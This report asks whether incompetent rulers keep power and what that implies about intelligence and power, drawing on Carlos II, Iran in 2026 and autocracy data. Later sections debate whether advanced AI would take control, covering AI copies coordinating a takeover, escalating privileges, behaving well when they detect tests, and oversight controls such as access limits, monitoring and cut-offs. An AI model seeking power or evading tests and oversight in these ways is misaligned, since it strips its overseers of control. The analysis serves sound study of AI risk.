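# Can incompetent or dysfunctional institutions hold power for long? The historical evidence

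## What the question asks and how competence and power are measured

Carlos II was king of Spain from 1665 until his death in 1700, though by most accounts he was never fit to govern. He inherited the throne at four, about the age at which he learned to speak, and could not walk until he was eight. His parents were uncle and niece, and their ancestors had married relatives for generations. Geneticists measure inbreeding with a coefficient, the probability that a person's two copies of a gene both descend from the same ancestral copy. It is 0.25 for the child of a brother and sister. In *The Role of Inbreeding in the Extinction of a European Royal Dynasty*, Alvarez, Ceballos and Quinteiro (2009) calculated a coefficient of 0.254 for Carlos from a pedigree of more than 3,000 people, but they call their genetic explanation of his illnesses highly speculative. Carlos still reigned for thirty-five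 years, and his family, the Habsburgs, lost the Spanish throne because he left no heir.

This report asks whether an institution can hold power for long while it is incompetent or dysfunctional, and what follows about intelligence and power if it can. An institution is an organised body with offices and rules that outlast the people in it. Students of politics have long puzzled over how a government that fails at its work can go on governing, but ruling parties, armies, public agencies and companies can also do their jobs badly for decades.

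### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Writers who cite cases like that of Carlos tend to treat three claims as one. The first is that rulers do not lose power by governing badly. The second is that superior intelligence does not by itself bring power, so the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. Some writers go further and conclude that the less able can keep control of the more able, as when a dull king gives orders to brilliant ministers and they obey.

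Carlos is decent evidence that a ruler can govern badly without losing power, at least for a while, though he is only one case. He is much weaker evidence about whether intelligence brings power, because he inherited the crown and nobody tested his ability first. His reign shows that a ruler can do without intelligence, but to learn whether great intelligence would win power for someone who had none, we have to look at able people who wanted power and failed to get it.

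Carlos comes close to being a counterexample to the idea that the less able can control the able, because other people governed in his name. His mother, Mariana, ruled as regent until he was eighteen. After that, he could neither govern in person nor choose his ministers nor keep them in office, according to a 1938 verdict by the economic historian Earl Hamilton, quoted by the economists Ottinger and Voigtländer in *History's Masters*.

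One claim can also be true without the other. A regime may survive misrule because nobody abler ever got near power, so its rulers never had to control able subordinates. Or poor governing may shorten every reign while intelligence still fails to bring power, if generals with loyal regiments replace failed rulers instead of the ablest candidates.

### Competence, skill and two kinds of power

Governing competence is the ability to achieve the public goals a government claims to pursue, such as food supply, growth, order and defence. Political skill is the ability to win and keep office, whether or not the government achieves those goals.

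In 2026 Iran's regime governed badly but kept power. American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February and started a war. The economy was 10% smaller in the second quarter than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*, and the currency was close to freefall. In January the regime had crushed nationwide protests and killed thousands of people. Once the war began, its loyalists filled city squares every night so that protesters could not, and the authorities carried out nearly 700 executions in the year. By November the regime saw domestic unrest as a less immediate threat. Wartime patriotism also helped, so the regime's survival was not due to political skill alone.

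The same case shows why competence is hard to judge from results, which also depend on circumstances. An economy that shrinks under bombardment and a naval blockade is not good evidence that its managers are incompetent, and Hindustan Times credits President Masoud Pezeshkian with handling the damage better than many had expected. Anyone who counts every slump and famine as incompetence will mislabel some governments that were only unlucky, and will then wrongly treat their survival as evidence that incompetent governments can last.

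An institution is dysfunctional if it persistently fails at its stated purposes, by measures that do not include whether it stayed in power. If "dysfunctional" also meant "losing power", no dysfunctional institution could last, and the definition would settle the question without any historical evidence. Similarly, if holding on to power counted as proof of ability, Carlos would be an able king, and no evidence could ever show an incompetent one lasting. Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals creates the same problem when the goal is power, because it makes the most powerful person alive the most intelligent by definition.

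Workable measures of competence exist. In 1913 Frederick Adams Woods, a biologist whose grades for several hundred European reigns Ottinger and Voigtländer reuse, judged each state on its finances, army, navy, commerce, agriculture, law and order, the condition of its people and its standing abroad, among other things. He did not include whether the monarch kept his throne. He did include territorial change, which is closer to survival than the other items because a state that keeps losing land will eventually lose its capital. Woods also graded the rulers' mental ability, which raises a different problem, because a historian who knows that Spain declined under Carlos can easily conclude that Carlos was a fool. It is therefore very useful to have separate evidence for the ruler's ability and the state's results.

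Nominal power is holding the title, while effective power is deciding what happens. Carlos held the title for thirty-five years but perhaps never had much effective power.

Iran is again a current example. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses supreme leaders, picked Khamenei's son Mojtaba on 8 March 2026, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*. The supreme leader has authority over the armed forces, the judiciary and state broadcasting. Yet Mojtaba stayed away from his father's main funeral ceremonies and did not even send a written message, Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in July in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*. Gulf News' *Unseen for nine months* reports that the authorities had released no new photograph or recording of him more than nine months after the war began, though an influential body of clerics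 in Qom had meanwhile raised his religious rank. According to Hindustan Times, six men from the national security council dominate decisions, four of them generals or former commanders.

That account may be right, but it is an inference. Written directives still go out under Mojtaba's name, and on 9 November Pezeshkian said Mojtaba had given an instruction to seek a negotiated settlement with the United States, according to Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?*. An outsider cannot easily tell whether Mojtaba is ruling out of sight or others are using his name. Although nominal power is publicly recorded, effective power nearly always has to be inferred from who got his way. Historians of Carlos's court face the same difficulty with older documents.

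Even a ruler with full effective power needs somebody's support. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors distinguish the winning coalition, the people whose support a ruler must have to stay in office, from the selectorate, everyone who could become a member of that coalition. In a dictatorship with a ruling party, the selectorate can be huge and the winning coalition tiny. The ruler can then stay in office without serving the public, by rewarding a few insiders at the expense of everybody else.

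### Three clocks

To measure how long rulers lasted, one must first define who the rulers are. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz separate three durations that other researchers had often used interchangeably. A leader's tenure ends when that person leaves office. A regime, meaning the group that rules and the rules by which it picks leaders, can outlast many leaders. It ends when a different group takes over or when the basic rules change enough to bring one in. An autocratic spell is the unbroken run of years in which a country is undemocratic, and it ends only when the country becomes democratic.

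They use Iran since 1925 to show the difference, and the events of 2026 bring their example up to date.

| Clock | What stops it | Iran since 1925 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's tenure | The person loses office or dies | Five leaders: two shahs, then Ruhollah Khomeini (1979 to 1989), Ali Khamenei (1989 to 2026) and Mojtaba Khamenei (since March 2026) |
| Regime's duration | A different group takes power, or the rules for choosing leaders change fundamentally | The monarchy, 54 years (1925 to 1979); the Islamic Republic, 47 years so far |
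| Autocratic spell | Democracy | 101 years so far |

Someone who says that "Iran's rulers" have lasted might mean about 37, 47 or 101 years. Each figure also depends on judgement. Some observers regard Mohammad Mossadegh's government in the 1950s as democratic, which would interrupt the 101-year period of autocratic rule. Geddes and colleagues disagree, arguing that the Shah could still choose governments and open or close the political system as he pleased.

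Whether the regime ended in 2026 is also arguable. Under their coding rules, a regime ends if the ruling group changes the basic rules enough that a different group supplies the leaders or selects the major policies. A council with a majority of generals, standing in for a cleric, comes fairly close to that. But the Assembly of Experts chose the new leader, and under the constitution the council's decisions still need his confirmation, as Outlook India notes. For now, the better reading seems to be that this is the same regime under its third leader.

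Estimates of how long autocracies last vary a good deal depending on whether researchers count leaders, regimes or spells of continuous autocratic rule. Geddes and colleagues cover autocracies from 1946 to 2010 in countries of more than a million people. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before ouster, half the average duration of a regime. The dictatorship survived the dictator's fall about half the time. A researcher who treats every change of leader as a change of regime will therefore understate autocratic stability by about 50 percent. Counting spells instead overstates how long regimes last, since the median spell was 23 or 28 years, depending on the data set, and the median regime lasted 14.

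The choice between timing individual dictatorships and timing spells, the unbroken periods a country spends under dictatorship, affects whether poor governing appears to threaten rulers' hold on power. Adam Przeworski and his co-authors concluded in *Democracy and Development* that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships, but they had timed spells. If a slump brings down one dictatorship and another replaces it, the spell continues and the crisis appears to have done the rulers no harm. Geddes and colleagues point out that the finding supports only the narrower claim that crises do not raise the odds of democracy. The endings that a count of spells misses come disproportionately from poorer countries under military rule or under one man with wide personal discretion, and these cases are especially relevant to whether failure brings regimes down.

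### Counting the regimes that fell

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that lasted while ignoring those that did not. Long misrule is memorable, so it is easy to list incapable kings and ruinous governments that held power for decades. Such a list proves that bad rulers can last, but it cannot show how often they do, or whether governing well would have made them any safer, because it omits the badly run regimes that collapsed within a few years.

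The annual breakdown rate is the share of existing regimes that end in a given year. In a hypothetical example, 100 well-run regimes have a rate of 5% and 100 badly run ones have a rate of 10%. After thirty years, the expected number of survivors is 100 × 0.95³⁰, or about 21, among the well run and 100 × 0.90³⁰, or about 4, among the badly run. A writer looking for durable misrule will find those four, even though bad government doubled the risk of breakdown each year.

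The remedy is to count every regime, including those that fell. Geddes and colleagues list 280 autocratic regimes, of which 54 were still in power in 2010, so a study of only the survivors would have missed about four in five. For regimes still in power, the time so far is only a minimum, as with the Islamic Republic's 47 years.

The same error can distort the argument about intelligence. Biographies of rulers describe people of both ordinary and great intelligence who gained power, but contain little about the able people who tried and failed. To learn whether ability raises the chance of gaining power, we also need evidence about those who failed, but they leave fewer records than rulers do.

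People who argue about advanced AI care about the answer for two reasons. Some expect a superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work, to take control from human institutions, and that expectation looks weaker if the less able have regularly kept control of the more able. Others worry about the humans who would own such systems. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that a small group with a huge AI workforce could seize power over existing institutions or make them obsolete. The result might be lock-in, in which a ruler, institution or set of values becomes very hard to change for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human would make it technically feasible to build institutions that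 pursue a chosen goal for millions of years. The paper does not claim that anyone will build such institutions, and its argument does not require superintelligence.

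## The case that power comes from position, not intelligence

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (16 May 2026) disputes the assumption that enough intelligence turns into power by itself, which is common among people who expect a superintelligence to take control. His essay starts from a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point and added that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

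The inference is a little hasty, because Stalin reached his goals with an army, a secret police and the labour of a whole country, and his results reflect those resources as well as his own ability. A definition of intelligence could allow for this by comparing what each person would achieve from the same starting point, and Stalin might then rank much lower. But nobody can run that comparison on rulers, and people who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals seldom specify an equal starting point. Patel's complaint that their definition equates intelligence with power seems fair.

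Patel then tries a narrower meaning of intelligence, skill at handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes in the mind. The most powerful people clearly don't have the most of this skill. Patel guesses that extreme power may correlate with it even less than with height, and remarks that physicists do not run the world. He gives no figures, and physicists could easily be out of power even if intelligence helped people gain it, which is roughly what one reader replied to him. Suppose that intelligence and power both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.3 between them (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). A ruler who is one in a million for power stands about 4.75 standard deviations above the average, so the ruler's expected IQ is 100 + 15 × 0.3 × 4.75, or about 121. In a country of 100 million people, nearly eight million would have a higher IQ than that. The view therefore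 holds only if ability has a weak effect on who gains power, compared with everything else that matters.

### Authority, and how people get it

Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get lots of people to work with you. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us about this. Players of Go begin with an empty board and the same kind of pieces, so little except reasoning can decide who wins, whereas a president begins with a treasury, an army and officials who obey whoever holds the office. Trump is powerful, Patel writes, because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate and that government gives him a lot of authority.

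Carlos II fits this account well, since he inherited his title and kept it without any ability to govern. Stalin fits it less well, because he had to win his position against rivals. Legitimacy can explain why an office is powerful without explaining how anyone gets it, and the abilities that help people get it may be considerable.

Patel grants much of this. He calls today's most powerful rulers very competent and clever, and he thinks a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he doubts that the training that now makes AI systems very good at economically valuable tasks, such as coding, also makes them much better at gaining power.

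### Individuals and groups

Patel's best evidence is the economist Garett Jones's finding that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with that person's income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. Patel explains the difference by spillovers, the benefits that one person's intelligence brings to others. In his view, people in smarter societies save more and work together better, which lets them make things as complicated as semiconductors and spacecraft. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died so poor that he was buried in an unmarked pauper's grave. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and Patel believes they helped it build a global empire.

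The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because luck affects one person's income a great deal but largely cancels out across millions of people. National income could therefore track national intelligence closely even if no one benefited from other people's intelligence. A larger gain in income per IQ point between countries than between people in one country would be better evidence of such spillovers. Some of the correlation probably also arises because richer countries can pay for the schooling and health care that raise test scores. Jones's finding about individuals concerns income, which is at best a rough guide to power.

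If Patel is right about groups, he concedes an important point to his opponents. Trevithick and his fellow engineers did not run Britain, but they made it stronger against other countries. On this reading, position determines who directs a country's power, while the ability of its people determines how much power it has. A group of very able AI systems might beat human groups for the same reason Britain beat its rivals. Some readers replied to Patel that a single AI system is already a group, because it can copy itself.

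Patel accepts that AI could become dominant. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, which he finds more plausible than one AI outthinking everybody. He and people who fear a takeover disagree largely about how AI would get there.

### Obstacles that intelligence does not remove

Even a very able planner needs materials and other people's consent. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (October 2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that a lack of intelligence is not what holds back economic growth, since humanity already has more brainpower than ever. At 10% annual growth, he argues, China, America and Europe would soon run out of farmland, water, energy and almost everything else. Designers of physical products also have to build things, watch them fail and try again, and he thinks no amount of superintelligence could replace that process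 with simulation.

He asserts this last point more than he argues for it. He himself praises AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and its predictions have spared biologists some slow laboratory work. Better prediction can evidently reduce trial and error, though it may never remove it.

His example of a city's water supply is much stronger. An engineer at a leading AI firm suggested that advanced AI could soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for it. Unionised workers at the water authority fear that automation will take their jobs, business owners don't want anyone digging up their streets, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many places armed gangs buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate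 prices, and will use violence against anyone who gets in the way. Fukuyama says a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles and still be unable to overcome them.

That is a good reason to think that technical knowledge does not bring the power to use it. But many cities did build water systems, so somebody there must have bought off, outvoted or outwaited the opponents. Fukuyama says the missing piece is a plan for putting the system in place in a particular city. Intelligence could help, at least partly, with working out whom to compensate and in what order.

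In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus applies a similar argument to stories of AI takeover. He borrows the term "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used it for the obstacles a plan meets in practice. Elkus complains that only the humans in these stories meet any friction. The AI has no body and depends on people for everything, yet it never has serious trouble getting them to cooperate.

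Elkus's main case is Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it largely alone and in secret, and relied on his secret services to gather information, recruit collaborators and stir up unrest inside Ukraine. Nobody around him had the power to contradict him. Informants, spies and senior officers each told their superiors what they wanted to hear, so the reports Putin received were badly wrong about whether Ukrainians would fight. Elkus takes this as evidence that a clever man can fail because he depends on others.

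The invasion is also evidence that position is not enough. Putin had more authority than almost anyone alive, and by Elkus's own account that authority made his information worse. The invasion went badly, but he stayed in office, and four years later Patel's questioner still ranked him among the three most powerful people in the world. So the case shows that a ruler can keep power after a disastrous decision more clearly than it shows how much intelligence is worth.

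Elkus also gives smaller examples. Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to trick the companies' software into raising fares, and American public health authorities, despite their enormous expertise, could not get the public to wear masks reliably during the Covid-19 pandemic. He admits that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios.

### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turn these doubts into a general account of AI. They think intelligence is too ill-defined to place humans and machines on a single scale. Instead, they use capability, which is roughly what a system can do, and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools give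 them the power to alter the planet's climate.

This is good evidence that biology alone doesn't determine how much power a species has. It is weaker evidence that intelligence matters little, because people had to invent the tools. The definition of power is also very broad. An engineer who dams a river and a dictator who jails his opponents both modify their environment, but only the dictator has the kind of power that governments and rebels fight over.

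Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is most useful when they apply it to the fear of losing control. The fear is that growing capability will give AI systems more and more power, and that this power will lead to a loss of human control. People who expect superintelligence tend to think that nobody can stop the growth in power, and they concentrate on alignment, making sure that a powerful system does not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power at all. A company can give a system access only to what its task requires, audit it before release, monitor it in use and install cut-offs that halt it at a safety limit. A very capable system might then have very little power, much as a brilliant clerk may have no authority to sign a cheque. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want such controls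 for their own reasons, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

Kapoor has since repeated this argument. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of an interview with him, he holds that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield real-world power. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), which builds on work that calls it a category error to regard large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making. Others strongly disagree. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other things, that control would be enough without alignment.

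Narayanan and Kapoor's later writing shows more clearly how much they expect of institutions. In September 2025 they explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot escape them by improving its own design. As an example of how strongly institutions can resist change, they noted that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising.

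But an institution too rigid to adopt a useful technology may also be too rigid to guard against a dangerous one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) concedes that slow adoption gives no protection against people who misuse AI, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. It proposes relying instead on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. But it also says that decades of accumulating veto points and procedure have hampered the American state, which would have to fund and coordinate much of that resilience. The paper is concerned with misuse by humans, but the same problem applies to AI systems that seek power, because external limits hold only while some institution is competent enough to maintain them.

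### The argument as premises

None of these writers sets out the whole case, and they would not all accept every part of it. Together, their arguments support the conclusion that an AI system will not take control merely by being more capable than people, because people and institutions decide how much power it gets. This conclusion needs five premises.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
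|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody can rule without the cooperation of many other people. | Historical, testable | Rulers who held a country for years with hardly anyone's help |
| 2. People mostly cooperate with whoever holds an accepted position, however able that person is. | Historical, testable | Soldiers and officials who regularly desert weak rulers for abler rivals |
| 3. Ability has only a weak effect on who gets such a position. | Historical, testable | Contests for power that the abler candidates usually won, with the losers counted too |
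| 4. Intelligence cannot remove the material limits and conflicting interests that block a plan. | Partly historical | Blocked reforms that went through because of a better plan, with no extra money, force or authority |
| 5. What holds for able humans will also hold for AI systems far more capable than any human. | A forecast, which history cannot settle | AI systems that gain power over people who are trying to withhold it |

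The cases of hereditary kings such as Carlos can show whether people obey a ruler regardless of ability, but not whether ability helps people win a position. For that, we need evidence about everyone who took part in contests such as elections, coups and struggles inside ruling parties. This third premise is probably the least secure of the historical ones. Patel's remark about physicists does not test it, because he doesn't ask how many physicists ever wanted to rule.

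Any such test has to measure ability before the contest is over. Winning people's trust and judging whom to betray are both skills. If defenders of this view classify every skill that wins power as "authority" or "charisma" and reserve the word "intelligence" for solving equations, no evidence could count against them. They would be making the reverse of the mistake that Patel found in his own definition.

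Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that chance plays a large part in these matters and that skilled people already come close to the best anyone could do.

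The condition about self-interest affects what counts as evidence. In one set of persuasion tests that the paper criticises, people either said whether they believed a claim or gave up a £20 bonus to charity. An AI that regularly talked officials into surrendering their own authority would refute the prediction, but one that raised more donations than professional fundraisers would not, because people often give to charity willingly. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience, so any close result would be open to dispute.

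They also acknowledge in a footnote to their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology that their whole thesis might be mistaken. They think that is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, repeatedly improving its own capabilities.

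## The case that greater capability wins control in the end

People who expect a superintelligence to take control tend to think that Patel leaves out most of what matters when he uses the narrower meaning of intelligence, skill with abstract concepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this complaint as early as 2007 in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*. He wrote that people who hear the word "intelligence" picture a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, or a professor who couldn't survive outside a university, and then say that success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". His own standard example of intelligence is a human being, with everything a human brain can do. That includes persuading people, planning and building coalitions, so the fact that physicists don't rule shows only that physics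 is a narrow skill.

Yudkowsky gives a similar answer to people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or who ask where an AI would get money. He points out that the first humans had neither, and that human minds invented both. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks guns and money are separate from intelligence. It is less help to one clever person facing a gun today, because humans took thousands of years to invent guns and money, and other people now hold most of them. As Yudkowsky himself says, money also works only because people keep believing in it, which is close to Patel's point about trust.

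### Humans and other apes

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues from a comparison between species. Humans dominate the planet because their brains can do a few things that other animals' brains can't, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, Bostrom argues, our fate might depend on them in the same way. He credits the brain with complex social organisation as well as technology, so he would not accept cooperation as a rival explanation of human power.

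Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, illustrate differences in intelligence by noting that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. The comparison appears in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't think their argument needs an exact definition of intelligence, just as a forest fire can burn people who don't know the chemistry of fire. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's thesis is that humans would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built.

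The comparison with gorillas is strong evidence that a large enough gap in mental ability can decide which species controls the other, even when the losing species is physically stronger. It is weaker evidence of how quickly that happens. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old and spent nearly all of that time in small bands with no control over the planet. An AI could gain control faster because it can learn from what people have already written. But gorillas never designed humans or had the chance to decide what humans could access. Bostrom also recognizes this difference and says our one advantage is that we make the first move.

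The broad definition of intelligence may also make "intelligence brings power" partly true by definition. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" for a set of capabilities, chiefly predicting and steering the world, whatever process produces them. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which is nearly the same as steering the world. We can test the claim by measuring prediction separately and in advance, for instance by asking rival politicians which of their colleagues will defect, and then seeing whether the better predictors win.

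### The replies to Patel

Lucas Klein, one of the readers who answered Patel, asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. He argued that gaining power also depends on traits such as charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power, but that intelligence may still matter a great deal.

The arithmetic supports him. If intelligence and power correlate at only 0.3, the typical ruler has an IQ of only about 121, yet a person with an IQ of 145 is about 85 times as likely as an average person to reach the top one in a million for power. Very clever people are so rare that they make up a small share of rulers despite their far better individual chances. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and bell curves may fit badly at such extremes, but Patel's observation that the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent is compatible with a large effect of intelligence.

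There is little direct evidence about how able people at the top are. Yudkowsky attended a gathering of what he called the mid-level power elite, about half of them chief executives, and was impressed by their ability. He admits that they were hardly typical executives, since the conference was closed and its organisers had thought to invite him. He also met only people who had succeeded.

Another reply is that people differ too little in ability for human history to be good evidence about much more capable systems. If the same 0.3 correlation between IQ and power held for a system 20 standard deviations above the human average, its expected power would be 6 standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a billion exceeds. Nobody knows whether the relation continues that far, and IQ has no agreed meaning for such a system. But anyone who uses the weak correlation among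 humans to argue that greater capability won't win control needs a reason to think the relation flattens out.

Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) is about a man who refuses to believe in large gaps in ability. Mr Humman, a chess player in a small town, puts himself in the same top tier as the local champion, whom he dismisses as a jack of all trades. Chess ratings measure such gaps. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 100-point lead gives 0.64, which still leaves the weaker player more than a third of the points, while an 800-point lead gives 0.99.

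Patel could answer that chess players start with equal pieces. A champion who starts without a queen can lose to a competent amateur, and an AI with no army, money or legal standing would start at a much greater disadvantage. Ratings from equal games don't measure how much material a given advantage in ability can make up for, so that question needs other evidence.

Patel doubts that training in work such as coding makes AI much better at gaining power, but *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on cognitive "superpowers", notes that narrow skills can produce others. A system that is very good at AI research, for example, might build its own social skills. Bostrom's superpowers include strategy, social manipulation and improving one's own intelligence. The weak point in this argument is that social skills are hard for an AI to practise. A program can play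 itself at chess millions of times and see who won, but it can't find out whether a general will change sides without a real general. Records of human behaviour and conversations with users would help, though they are a poor substitute for real conspiracies.

### Copies that cooperate

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous. They could come to outnumber people and have more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated against us. This argument is consistent with Patel's claim that power comes from getting many others to work together, but adds that AI might be better at it.

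Human plots are fragile because each additional member might betray the others. Suppose a coup needs 100 people and each has a 3% chance of informing the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody informs is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the plotters are instead copies of one AI that all make the same decision, with the same 3% chance of informing, the chance that nobody informs is 97%. Another reply to Patel describes thousands of copies that are nearly identical except for their immediate context. Klein adds that AI systems can share memories and communicate with each other more easily than with people.

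This seems to be a real advantage over human conspirators, but similarity also helps developers. They can test one copy thousands of times in private and learn how the others will probably behave, which no king could do with his generals. The test fails if the system recognises it and behaves well as a result. Copies that have different instructions and have seen different things may also decide differently. And a loyal group of copies still has to take control of resources from people.

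### Locks and keys

Some writers on AI risk describe this last difficulty as privilege escalation, the computer security term for a user gaining permissions that the system's administrators never gave. In their view, most individual power today consists of holding keys. A billionaire can move money because banks respond to his password and signature, and an heir can rule because officials respond to his descent. These keys work because people spent centuries arranging the world to respond to them. The holder needs no great intelligence to use them, whereas a hacker needs intelligence to get past a lock without the key.

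The account explains fairly well how Carlos II kept power. He held one of the most valuable crowns in Europe, and an abler Spaniard with no royal blood had no lawful way to get it. The account also weakens the comparison with apes, because when humans began to spread, they had to outwit predators and prey but didn't have to get past property law, passwords or chains of command.

Power also helps its holder gain more power, so a more intelligent challenger has to overcome a head start. Suppose that a ruler's resources grow by 2% a year, and that an abler challenger starts with a thousandth as much and grows by 10%. The challenger would need ln(1000)/(ln 1.10 − ln 1.02) years, or about 91, to catch up, and he would die before then. If his resources doubled every year, he would need about ten. On these invented figures, able humans would rarely overtake established rulers, but an AI that grew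 quickly and didn't age could. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson disputed that any one system would pull so far ahead of the rest of the world. He expected advances to spread among many competitors.

Someone who thinks in terms of locks can still expect a superintelligence to break them, perhaps with a technology that no existing lock was built to stop. But they should be uneasy that no individual in recorded history seems to have made a jump that large. Heads of government know from experience how much keys matter, so they may underrate intelligence. Self-taught outsiders, who are common among people worried about AI, may overrate it.

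*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of his argument hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, states as a separate premise that a superintelligence would have the "cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on earth under its control. Other premises concern what such a system would want. The argument about locks applies to the physical means, since a system could be brilliant and have very few of them. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

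### Precedents chosen for their success

Defenders of this view often cite history to show that small, able groups can overcome the barriers that protect those in power. Their examples include the few thousand Normans and allies who beat the English at Hastings, the East India Company, which came to rule much of India, Bismarck, and the Bolsheviks. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* adds the Spanish and Portuguese conquests, but it claims only that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region, and it warns that the cases prove nothing about AI.

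In October 1917, a disciplined Bolshevik minority seized Petrograd by taking the telephone exchange, the bridges, the railway stations and the government buildings while larger parties failed to organise a response. Communists tried something similar in Berlin in January 1919, in Hamburg in 1923, in Tallinn in 1924 and in Canton in 1927. All four risings failed within about a week, although the rebels had the Russian example to copy. This list includes only well-known failures, but anyone who judges the method by Petrograd alone will greatly overrate it.

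In July 1917 the Bolsheviks found themselves leading an armed demonstration in Petrograd. It collapsed, and Lenin fled to Finland. He was presumably no cleverer when they took power in October. In between, General Kornilov had marched on the capital, the government had turned to the left for help against him, and much of the garrison had lost any wish to defend the government. The Bolsheviks' ability didn't create this opening, though it may well have helped them use it.

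The usual examples of brilliant individuals have a similar flaw. Opponents who were probably less gifted stopped both Napoleon and Caesar, though only after heavy losses. Napoleon died a prisoner on Saint Helena, and Caesar's fellow senators stabbed him to death.

Selective examples are less of a problem for the claim that takeover is possible, since one success is enough to prove it. Even a low success rate would be alarming if attempts were frequent. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, though, because governments learn from the ones that fail.

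### Bad regimes as sheltered regimes

The view that ability wins in the end has to account for rulers like Carlos. Its defenders rarely explain such cases, but the view implies that badly run regimes last where no abler competitor can reach them. One reply to Patel comes close to this, arguing that groups with more collective intelligence generally win if they also have physical opportunities to use it. Similarly, the birds of Guam survived for a long time without snakes, but this didn't show that they could withstand the brown tree snake, which arrived in the middle of the twentieth century and wiped out most of the forest species.

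An ocean, a powerful ally or equally badly governed neighbours can protect a regime from stronger rivals. Louis XIV's France was much stronger than Carlos's Spain and took territory from it during his reign, but other powers fought on Spain's side because they feared France more. When Carlos died childless, his will gave the throne to Louis's grandson, so a stronger rival's family did get Spain in the end, though by inheritance rather than conquest.

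This explanation becomes impossible to disprove if we assume that every bad regime that survives was sheltered from abler rivals and every one that falls met one. Saying that capability wins "in the end" without giving a time limit also makes the claim hard to test. A fair test has to identify the abler competitors beforehand, by their organisation, forecasting or technical skill, and check that they had both a motive and an opportunity to take over. By that standard, Iran's survival in 2026 doesn't settle much, even though its attackers were far better equipped, because bombing a country is different from trying to rule it.

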